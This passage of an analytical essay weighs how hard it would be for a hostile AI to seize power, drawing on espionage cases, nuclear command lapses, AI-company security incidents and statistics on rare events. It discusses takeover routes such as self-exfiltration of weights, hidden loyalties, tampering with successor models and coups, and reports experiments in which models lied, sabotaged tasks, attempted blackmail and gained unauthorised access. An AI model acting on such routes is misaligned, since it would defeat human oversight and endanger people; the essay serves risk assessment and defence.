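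The messages made public are not subtle, and an AI system could easily write thousands like them. Slater's case is therefore a fair warning about theft, but it gives no success rate.

The Slater case is a poor example of a threat to the weapons. The charges concerned briefings about a foreign war and did not mention launch codes, American strike plans or access to equipment that sends orders. There is no sign that Slater had any role in launching weapons. Even a serving missile officer deceived by the same woman could not have launched a missile for her. He could have described his launch centre and perhaps broken some of its rules, but he would have lacked the codes that come from outside it, and the colleague beside him or other crews could have blocked him.

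### The Walker ring

John Walker's spy ring stole cipher keys, which were much closer to the means of command. These regularly changing settings let a cipher machine encode and decode messages. Walker, a Navy communications specialist with money troubles, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell them. He and his accomplices supplied keys for about 17 years, until the FBI arrested him in May 1985.

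Before Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radio specialist who could get the keys for him. He later brought in his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor who stole documents from an aircraft carrier. The Soviet Union also needed the machines that used the keys. North Korea had captured several when it seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, and it probably shared them with the Soviets. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said that the ring had let the Soviets read more than a million messages.

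Walker volunteered to spy, and the people he recruited already knew and trusted him. The Navy's vetting never exposed him, and the FBI began investigating only after his former wife, Barbara, reported him in November 1984.

The ring could have been more dangerous than a leak of documents, because someone with this kind of cipher key and the right machine could in principle write messages as well as read them. American missile submarines also had a weaker safeguard then, since their crews did not need a code from outside to unlock their missiles until the 1990s. But a launch order also had to match the sealed codes in a submarine's safe, and there is no public evidence that the ring sold those. A Soviet spy service had little reason to forge a launch order anyway, because the missiles were aimed at the Soviet Union.

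The greater risk was to the "always" half of the rule. Decoded messages could have helped the Soviet navy find and follow submarines, and in a war it might have destroyed some of them before they fired, partly blocking a launch. The two superpowers never fought that war, so nobody knows how much the stolen information would have helped.

### Minot, Y-12 and the missile officers' exams

Other failures at nuclear sites happened without any deception by an outsider. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, thinking the missiles were unarmed. The plane stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day, where staff eventually discovered the warheads. Nobody knew the warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

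Several people should have caught the mistake. The staff who took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them all failed to check them properly. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which carried no nuclear warheads. Each person seems to have relied on someone earlier having done the check. The mistake did not arm the warheads, whose locks and switches did not depend on anyone's attention. But the Air Force had seriously lost custody of the weapons, and an intruder who knew of such habits might have exploited them. Larsen, writing about the history of the command system, notes that the Air Force created a new nuclear command after this and other embarrassing mistakes in 2007 and 2008.

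Five years later, on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, broke into the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium for weapons. They cut through the fences, reached the outer wall of the storage building, painted slogans on it and splashed it with blood. They were outsiders who got in without tricking anybody. Some cameras were out of order, and guards were so used to false alarms that they responded slowly. One guard heard the activists hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work.

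The activists did not enter the building, and Y-12 has no part in sending launch orders, but the break-in is evidence about alertness. The guards had come to ignore their alarms, much as office workers ignore security warnings, even though they were protecting one of the most sensitive sites in the country.

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. Some had texted the answers to others. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into suspected drug use. At the height of the inquiry, the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, almost half of the base's missile crews, for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it. Commanders had come to expect perfect scores, well above the official pass mark, and officers believed their careers depended on getting them. The Air Force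 later removed nine commanders at the base.

### When two people fail together

The two-person rule is much stronger if the second person's mistakes have nothing to do with the first person's. For any given rule, the chance that both officers break it is:

P(both) = P(first officer) × P(second officer, given that the first has)

As an invented example, suppose each of two officers would break a certain rule on 1 percent of shifts. If they act independently, both break it on one shift in 10,000. If the second officer instead goes along with half of the first officer's violations, both break it on one shift in 200, or fifty times as often. The number of officers is therefore a poor measure of how safe the arrangement is.

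The Malmstrom officers did not behave independently. They had the same training, commanders and reasons to want a perfect score, and one person's cheating made it easier for others to cheat. Almost half of the officers were under suspicion, so about 23 percent of randomly chosen pairs (0.48 × 0.48) would have consisted of two suspects even if friends were no more likely to cheat together. These officers were certified and had passed the reliability programme.

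Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two smaller incidents in 2013, at Minot and Malmstrom, in which launch officers deliberately left the blast door of their underground centre open while one of them slept. The rules require both officers to be awake when the door is open. The Air Force punished the commander and the deputy in each crew. An officer can't check a colleague's actions while asleep, and won't report a violation they agreed to.

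An outsider could exploit such a shared habit with a story that convinces both officers, for example that an inspector is on the way and they should have the door open. If an attacker can deceive one crew member, the chance of deceiving the other should be higher than if the two officers' errors were independent.

The cheating does not show that the same officers would have joined in an unauthorised launch. They cheated to protect their careers and thought it posed little risk to anyone, and many had probably persuaded themselves that the exams did not matter. Very few people could believe that launching a nuclear missile did not matter. A second person is therefore a weaker check on ordinary shortcuts than on obvious crimes, so an attacker would do best to ask for something that looks like a shortcut.

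Safeguards work best together when they fail for different reasons, which is why the outside codes are valuable. A bad culture at one base can affect every officer there, but they would still lack a code that only the command centre can send.

### The intrusion at the nuclear weapons agency

In July 2025 hackers got into the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that designs and maintains the warheads. They used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and broke into many other organisations worldwide in the same campaign. Microsoft attributed attacks of this kind to three groups based in China. The Energy Department said the intruders had affected a very small number of its systems, and press reports said no classified information was known to have been taken.

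This attack did not require anyone to answer a message or give up a password. It fits the company data, where attackers most often get in through software flaws. The agency doesn't send launch orders, and the known intrusion was on its ordinary office systems, so the attackers were far from controlling a weapon. An office network could still hold useful information about the staff and suppliers of more sensitive sites.

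The Energy Department's ordinary networks had well-known problems. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), by the department's Office of Inspector General, reports on tests at 29 locations, including some run by the weapons agency. Nine locations had many devices running unsupported or outdated software. At one of them, inspectors found 660 weaknesses from missing updates on 17 of the 18 servers they tested, more than the year before. The department had dealt with only 19 of the inspectors' 63 earlier recommendations.

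These findings show that a nuclear agency's network is not necessarily a hardened target. They do not establish why the SharePoint intrusion succeeded. The inspectors finished their work in May 2025, before the intrusion, and the hackers exploited a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fully fixed, so even a well-run office could have fallen victim.

### Tests with secret results

In 2019 DOT&E took part in classified assessments of the command system's cybersecurity, which Strategic Command and others had requested. The testers briefed the Pentagon's most senior leaders, and DOT&E wrote that the results led to a "significant increase in focus". That phrase suggests that the testers found something worth fixing, but doesn't show how serious it was. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, which covers fiscal 2021, lists another special assessment of the system but gives no results.

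The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* (section 499 of Title 10) also requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess jointly each year whether the system could keep working through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another threat they identify. Each must state how confident they are that the nuclear deterrent would do its job against a "top tier cyber threat". Their report goes through the Pentagon's leadership to the defence committees in Congress. The requirement ends on 31 December 2027.

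A yearly review is better than none, but one of the two people who sign it is responsible for the system under review. The commanders can also only partly test whether their confidence is justified, because the Pentagon's red teams are weaker than the best foreign intelligence services. Withstanding the red teams would not show that the system could withstand those services, let alone a more capable AI.

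More independent checks exist. In 2021 Congress ordered an outside review, known as the Failsafe Review, of ways to prevent cyberattacks and other risks from leading to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. In January 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general announced an audit of the command system's security. The announcement suggests concern about that security but does not indicate what the auditors will find.

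Commanders also draw confidence from daily experience. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, telling Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. He also said he was confident the system worked but did not understand why or how. The institute argues that the command's testing methods may overstate the system's reliability in a war. Hyten's record is evidence that orders could get through in peacetime, but not that the system was free of intruders, because an intruder who wanted to forge an order or a warning would have no reason to interrupt the connection beforehand.

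The United States is also modernising the system, so a safety record earned with the old equipment may not apply to its replacement. The older parts were largely safe from hackers because they had no internet connection, and Knight-Boyle expects modernisation to make the system more vulnerable. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that maintaining and modernising it will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034, and reports that the Pentagon wants to use commercial systems.

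No successful unauthorised launch is publicly known, in the United States or anywhere else. A launch would be hard to keep secret, so there has probably never been one. But this is weak evidence that the safeguards would defeat a determined attacker, because nobody outside the governments concerned knows whether anyone has seriously tried. The states with the best spies have had good reason not to, since the missile might be aimed at them or start a war that destroyed them. Those risks might not deter an AI. The record also does not show that a determined attacker would succeed, because it contains no case in which a deceived employee, a stolen password or a hacked office network led to control of a weapon. False warnings caused by intruders would be harder to count than launches, because officials might attribute a brief alarm to a computer malfunction.

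## AI companies and the other targets a takeover would need

An AI might be able to take power without gaining control of any nuclear weapons. If so, it could ignore missile silos and their launch safeguards and attack less protected targets. The targets it would need depend on its goal, and writers on the subject assume different goals.

### What different scenarios require

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes a study he led in 2025. His team tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, and a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases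 could make the planet uninhabitable, but either would be immensely hard to do.

According to Vermeer, the AI could succeed only if it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal and gain control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and then keep going once nobody was left to support it. Vermeer lists persuasion separately from physical control, so an AI that was brilliant at persuading people would still have met only one of the four conditions.

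The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control without killing many people. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked. The organisation adds that an AI might manipulate people's beliefs so that they didn't resist, or steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people to do what it needed.

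The reply is right that a takeover doesn't require extinction, although a commenter fairly points out that RAND deliberately limited its study to extinction. But Rotterdam is a misleading guide to how much force an AI would need. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and they could not stop. Their government escaped to London and stayed in the war, and Germany's enemies freed the country five years later. An AI would need some equivalent of the German army, and it would also have to deal with the armies of other countries.

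The reply also points to a part of RAND's full study that Vermeer's article leaves out. The team considered three ways an AI might use nuclear weapons and treated two as serious risks: deceiving people with authority over the weapons, and gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. They ruled out extinction by nuclear weapons because they expected people to survive a nuclear winter, so the study is not evidence that the command systems are secure.

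Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about how people, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, could use AI to seize power in a single country. They might hack the robots and autonomous weapons that an army already uses. Controlling a fraction of the forces could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Alternatively, a company's leaders might build AI systems with a hidden loyalty, which would pass the army's tests and later carry out a coup. Forethought also warns that an AI with hidden aims of its own might help with a coup and then take power for itself.

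Forethought assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Hacking an army's robots also works only if the army depends on them. A coup in the leading AI country might eventually lead to control of the world, but only if rapid progress had made that country far stronger than all its rivals.

If an AI were secretly loyal to the plotters, they would not need to deceive any soldiers, because the army would install the AI itself. Stuxnet probably reached Natanz in a similar way, through companies that supplied the plant. An attacker who can tamper with the products a hardened organisation buys may not need to fool anyone who works there.

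The least demanding takeover scenarios require only computing power, money and willing people, and an AI could get much of this without a break-in. An AI with money could rent computers and hire contractors as any business does, and the contractors might never learn who employed them. With enough computing power, it could also use copies of itself as workers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert.

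### From hired help to nuclear command

These scenarios involve targets that differ greatly in how well their owners defend them. The order below, from softest to hardest, is a judgement based on public evidence:

| Target | What an AI could gain | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| People for hire | Physical work, a human face | Almost none |
| Banks, exchanges and cloud computing companies | Money, somewhere to run | Those of companies, some of them very good |
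| AI companies' office systems | Plans, staff details, contacts | Much like other technology companies |
| AI models and the systems that train them | Copies of itself, influence over later models | Designed to stop criminals, but not leading states |
| Military robots and autonomous weapons | Armed force | Little public evidence |
| Classified networks | Secrets, influence on decisions | Strong, but insiders have often defeated them |
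| Nuclear command systems | A launch, or the means to block one | Strongest, with codes and divided authority |

The security of military robots is the hardest to predict. An army might protect them as carefully as its missiles, or it might rush them into service during a crisis with much weaker protection. Forethought worries about a rushed deployment.

AI companies are the most useful case to examine. They hold far more valuable secrets than most businesses, and foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to want those secrets, but the companies' staff mostly work in ordinary offices without security clearances. An AI trying to escape its makers' control would also have to get past these companies' security first.

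### Five levels of security

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Someone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the safeguards or monitoring of the company that made it. In 2024 RAND published five security levels for weights, defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop |
|---|---|
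| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The leading hacking institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The very best of these institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The wording for level 5 is weaker than for the other levels. RAND requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop such operations.

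*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, places the leading AI companies at about level 3 on RAND's scale, with a few measures from level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Companies seldom rate themselves on this scale, but Anthropic's description of its own protections supports the estimate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside summary of the company's report, says that Anthropic designs its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers that combine several unknown software flaws, and it says that no leading AI developer can. Since RAND's level 3 includes insiders, Anthropic may fall slightly short of it.

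The summary lists ten measures that protect Anthropic's weights. Two people must approve access to the weights, and staff with special privileges on the company's cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems, which works well because weights are very large files. For example, if the weights took up 2 terabytes and a thief could copy only 1 gigabyte an hour (both numbers are invented), the theft would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, even if the thief had tricked an employee into helping. But the public can't tell how well the measures work, because Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten.

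Anthropic has also become less willing to promise level 4 on its own. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not implement the required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic has therefore made level 4 a recommendation for the industry. When it introduced the new policy in February, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

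By this account, a leading intelligence service could probably steal a model's weights if it made a determined effort. A future AI with comparable skills might manage it too, and would not need access to a classified network.

### Failures at AI companies

The publicly known failures are less serious than that. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The hacker's method of getting in is not publicly known, so the case is not evidence for or against social engineering.

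According to the US Justice Department, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his access to copy confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office, which made it look as if he was there when he was in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. He is more like the spies who already had access than an employee who falls for a trick, though the colleague may have believed an innocent explanation for scanning the badge.

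The following April, Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences, having decided it was too good at hacking for general release. *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had got access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

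Anthropic's August report seems to describe the same incident a little differently. According to the report, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a digital key, which gave them access to several models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody obtained weights or customer data.

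Neither account mentions an employee being deceived. The contractors used legitimate access to get more than Anthropic intended, as Snowden did at the NSA. They could query the model but not copy or alter it, and they lost access once Anthropic closed the gap. An AI that wanted its own copy of Mythos would have gained very little from the same access.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He may well be right, since misuse becomes more likely as more people have access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but this was a guess based on how easily a group on a chat forum had done it.

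In the most recent case, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to attack Anthropic under the company's programme for outside testers. Cathedral reported in October 2026 that the agents had reached Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that they got in by exploiting software from other companies. Anthropic says the agents never reached its source code or weights, and that it noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security.

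As at Oak Ridge in 2011, the intruders reached the office systems and are not known to have gone further. But nobody has shown that the agents tried to reach the weights, so the case is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects them. According to Cathedral, the agents found salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Someone with that information would know which employees might feel underpaid and how their colleagues write to one another. A software attack might therefore make social engineering easier, and an AI could do both.

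None of these cases is known to have involved a stranger tricking an employee or to have led to the theft of a leading model's weights. But the list is short, and a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would have kept quiet about it.

### Who counts as an insider

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed which insiders its security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic (2026). The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but the new standard would not have covered most of the people who have seriously damaged intelligence agencies, including Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes, who both worked for foreign governments.

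Excluding sophisticated insiders is at least realistic. The CIA failed to catch Ames for almost nine years, and an AI company without clearances or counterintelligence officers could hardly promise to do better. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the 2026 policy again requires some protection against insiders and recommends that the industry guard against everyone up to the chief executive. Since the August report still leaves out sophisticated insiders, the requirement presumably covers less capable ones. Forethought also wants security against senior executives, because they are best placed to give an AI a hidden loyalty.

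An AI model can be an insider too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model working inside a company might try to copy itself out. The essay's main concern is models that the public never sees, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of these models have access to the systems that train their successors. They could tamper with the next model without deceiving staff or getting past a firewall, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop them.

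### AI models on classified networks

Governments have begun to give AI models the same sort of start. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use of their models between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence work. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, documented some of the results in June 2026. The Pentagon now runs AI models on networks that hold classified information (Impact Levels 6 and 7). AI agents that staff create on its own platform, GenAI.mil, may also work with its most sensitive unclassified data. The platform has had more than 1.3 million users.

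An AI that searches for security flaws to fix them also learns where they are. The NSA reportedly uses AI models to look for flaws, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) reports that a model found some in classified systems, although it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately.

All this weakens the case for relying on strong defences against entry, because an AI that the Pentagon has installed would not need social engineering to get in. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models fit the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". But most of the rules were written for people, so programmes for detecting dangerous insiders may not cover an AI.

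In experiments, AI models have lied to their operators, sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail and tried to gain access they did not have. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not do the same once deployed. However, Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models running without their cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

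Still, being on a classified network does not give a model control of a weapon. An impact level describes how sensitive the information in an environment may be, not what a program there is allowed to do. Suppose an analyst uses a model to summarise reports. If the model can read only the files the analyst gives it and can produce only text, it is inside the network but controls almost nothing there. It could not leak anything without a route out of the network, and it could not send an order to a missile crew.

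Isolation would also make it harder for copies of a model to work together. A copy on a classified network could not easily communicate with one on the internet, so both would need the same plan from the start, much as Stuxnet had to carry all its instructions.

Narrow permissions give less protection if staff widen them. Staff carried thumb drives onto SIPRNet despite the risk, probably because it was convenient, and letting an AI open files, run programs and send messages for them will be convenient too. An AI could also influence a government's thinking through its advice alone, as Montes did. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that militaries use AI to identify and prioritize targets. A model that deliberately did this badly could affect whom an army attacked, even if a person approved every strike.

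Using the same model in many places creates a further weakness. If one copy checks another's work, both may make the same mistake or share the same hidden aim, like the missile officers at Malmstrom who cheated together. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, which would make a shared failure less likely. In one respect, an AI is easier to vet than a human insider, because testers can put the same model through thousands of invented temptations before giving it access, which nobody could do to Ames. The tests would be less useful if the model could tell it was being tested.

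### Avoiding the hardest targets

An AI could probably gather a great deal of power without entering a hardened organisation from outside. It could earn or steal money, rent computers, hire people and attack the weakest of several AI companies. It would need to break into only one. If ten companies each had what it wanted, and it had an independent 20 percent chance of success at each, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent.

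The odds change if the AI must succeed everywhere. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If a takeover required the AI to neutralise all nine, and it had an independent 80 percent chance with each, its chance of success would be 0.8^9, or about 13 percent. The 80 percent is invented too, and the independence is doubtful. If a method that worked on one country worked on all of them, the chance could be as high as 80 percent. But countries build their command systems separately and distrust one another's technology, so a method that depended on the details of one system would be unlikely to work on the rest.

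The best argument that an AI couldn't avoid the hardest targets for ever is that governments could fight back. A government that recognised what was happening could cut off the electricity to data centres, arrest the people helping the AI or bomb its facilities. Most of this would not require nuclear weapons. Money and hired workers would be little help against an army, and an AI that depended on large data centres would be easy to find. To keep power, the AI would have to make sure that armed states could not or would not resist.

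But an AI could achieve that without breaking into their command systems. Governments might come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would ruin them. It might gain control of one powerful state through a coup and leave that state's officers at their posts, obeying orders that looked lawful. It could also threaten retaliation, or run on so many computers in so many countries that no single government could stop it, even one with nuclear weapons, which are a poor defence against software running in its own cities.

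Each of these alternatives has its own requirements. Governments would take years to become that dependent, and some might refuse. A coup would still require control of enough armed force to deter the rest of the army, and the AI would still have to deal with the other nuclear states. To threaten retaliation credibly, the AI would have to acquire weapons or some other means of doing great harm before anyone stopped it. An AI could put off confronting armed states, perhaps for a long time, but it would be safe only if those states failed to act while they still could.

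## What the cases share and where they differ

Ten of the best-documented cases appear below. The time runs from the first known move until the access ended or somebody discovered it.

| Case | Who acted first | Insider's part | Time | People inside | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian exercise, 2018 (test) | Researchers with false profiles | Deceived | Weeks | One at a time | Response, brief control of a soldier | It was a test |
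| Oak Ridge, 2011 | Outsiders, by email | Deceived | About a week | Probably two | Theft | Administrators found infected machines |
| Agent.btz, 2008 | Unclear | Careless | Some months | One | Entry | The military noticed it |
| Snowden | The insider | Willing, with at least one colleague partly deceived | About 11 months | One or more | Theft | Newspapers published the documents |
| Ames | The insider | Willing | Almost nine years | One | Theft | Bank deposits |
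| Montes | A friend working for Cuba | Willing | About 16 years | One | Theft, a little influence | A colleague's old report |
| Walker ring | The insider | Willing | About 17 years | Four | Theft | His former wife told the FBI |
| Natanz | Foreign intelligence services | Recruited engineer, probably unwitting contractors | About six years | Several | Control | The worm spread too far |
| Slater | Probably the online contact | Willing, perhaps deceived about her | About two months | One | Theft | Not public |
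| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractors | Willing | About two weeks | A few | Entry | Unclear |

Natanz is the only case in which outsiders took control of guarded machinery, and it took at least five intelligence services about six years. Stealing information was far easier. Ames, Montes and Slater could each do it alone because their jobs let them see secrets.

Most of the insiders who did serious harm, including Slater and the colleague who lent Snowden a certificate, knew they were breaking the rules. The main exception is the contractors who probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz, and nobody had to persuade them of anything. Staff at Oak Ridge also didn't know they were breaking the rules, but they only clicked a link. No stranger in the ten cases talked a loyal employee into doing something grave that the employee believed was allowed, although the case of the engineer at Natanz may come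 close.

Security measures seldom exposed the culprits, and investigators caught Ames through his bank deposits only after almost nine years. If discovery depends this much on luck, other cases are probably still undetected.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Nobody can calculate a success rate for hardened targets, because nobody has counted the attempts, some of the successes are secret, and the cases people discuss are the famous ones. These problems distort any estimate in different directions.

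Leaving out failed attempts makes hardened targets look easier than they are. *DCSA Director* (Joyce, 2025) reports a speech in which the director of DCSA said that one of America's largest defence contractors deals with 65,000 phishing attempts a month. If one of the resulting 780,000 attempts a year led to a serious breach, the public would hear about that one and not the other 779,999. The figure covers the contractor's ordinary email, not attempts on classified networks, but it gives an idea of how many failures can go unreported for each publicised success.

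Recruitment attempts are harder to define. PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025) quotes a letter in which the Speaker of the House of Commons described the spies' aim as collecting information and laying the groundwork for long-term relationships. A friendly message that asks for nothing might begin a five-year recruitment or lead nowhere. MI5 has counted approaches and Herbig has counted successes, but nobody has published both numbers for the same group of people.

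Secrecy has the opposite effect and makes hardened targets look safer than they are. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more American spies whom the government has not made public, and others whom nobody has caught. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes thefts of nuclear material from sites whose managers did not know that anything was missing. It also cites a study of 120 types of seal meant to reveal tampering. Testers could defeat every type, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections detecting it.

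This bias is much stronger for theft than for control. An intruder who blacks out a city or launches a missile can't hide it, but one who copies a file leaves the original in place and may go unnoticed. Stuxnet is a partial exception, because its makers disguised their sabotage as ordinary breakdowns for years.

Famous cases make attackers look more successful and more destructive than they usually are. About a quarter of the people on Herbig's list never managed to pass anything on, and few readers will have heard of them. Famous cases also come disproportionately from countries with open courts and a free press, which is one reason so many of the cases above are American. A foreign agency that executes its traitors in secret may have just as many.

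Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected serious mistakes, and noticed that two cases they had chosen to illustrate other points also involved insiders working together. They call this a telling sign of how important such conspiracies are. But one would expect more than one person to have failed in a disaster, so a collection of disasters can't show how common conspiracies are.

For mass phishing, leaving out failed attempts is almost certainly the biggest error. If investigators had found only one success in ten, the true rate would be ten times higher, but counting the failed emails could make it hundreds of thousands of times lower. For recruitment, it is unclear which error is bigger. A foreign service may make only a few serious approaches to a particular agency's staff, and the spies it recruits take great care to stay hidden.

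### When nothing has happened yet

As far as the public knows, nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authority. Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a perfect record over a limited number of patients does not mean the risk is zero. But it does limit how large the risk is likely to be.

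Suppose that each of n independent attempts has the same chance p of success. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every attempt fails, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 26 percent after ten attempts and about 1 percent after 300. Ten failures rule out very little, because an attacker who succeeds one time in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. For more than 30 attempts, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts.

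The limit is also not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper limit was 1.8 percent. But the old agent had caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. When the researchers assumed beforehand that the new agent was probably about as safe, the upper limit fell to 0.11 percent.

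With very few trials, the starting assumptions matter even more. Statisticians have several standard ways of assuming almost nothing in advance, and Winkler and colleagues show that after ten trials without an event, these give upper limits on the event's probability ranging from close to zero to 24 percent. Two people could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a target that withstood ten attacks was nearly impregnable.

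Choosing the highest figure is not always cautious, either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper limit for the false alarm rate made the disorder seem less likely, giving her a 1.8 percent chance of having it, compared with 5.3 percent under a better estimate. Similarly, a government that used the highest possible estimate of the risk to its missiles might spend too little on protecting AI companies.

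For nuclear command systems, the formula fails for a simpler reason: nobody outside the governments concerned knows n. The absence of any launch is strong evidence that p is low if intruders have made 300 serious and independent attempts to cause one, but if they have made none, every value of p from 0 to 100 percent fits the record equally well.

Counting years instead of attempts gives a limit on how often unauthorised launches happen, not on how often attempts succeed. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and putting n = 80 into the formula gives an upper limit of 3.7 percent a year. That limit could change completely if an attacker appeared who was keener to try.

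Even a known number of attempts can be misleading if the attempts are not independent, as when a red team tries the same flaw at 300 offices. The Pentagon knows how many times its testers have tried to breach each command. If it published those numbers, outsiders could at least calculate a limit on the success rate of attackers as skilled as the testers.

### Needing one person or two

The number of people an attacker needs can matter more than how persuasive the attacker is. Suppose, in an invented example, that any one of 20 employees could supply what an attacker wants, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of going along when approached. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of winning over at least one is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent.

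Now suppose the organisation divides the same 20 people into ten pairs, and the attacker must fool both members of a pair. If the two decide independently, the chance of fooling a given pair is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. The chance of fooling at least one of the ten pairs is about 0.025 percent, nearly 400 times lower than before, even though each person is just as easy to fool.

| What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
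|---|---|
| One particular person | 0.5 percent |
| Any one of 20 people | 9.5 percent |
| Both members of any of ten pairs, deciding independently | 0.025 percent |
| The same, if the second goes along half the time that the first does | 2.5 percent |
| The same, if the second always goes along when the first does | 4.9 percent |

Most of this protection disappears if the two people's failures are linked, as they were among the missile officers at Malmstrom. If the second person goes along in half the cases where the first does, the chance that both fail rises a hundredfold.

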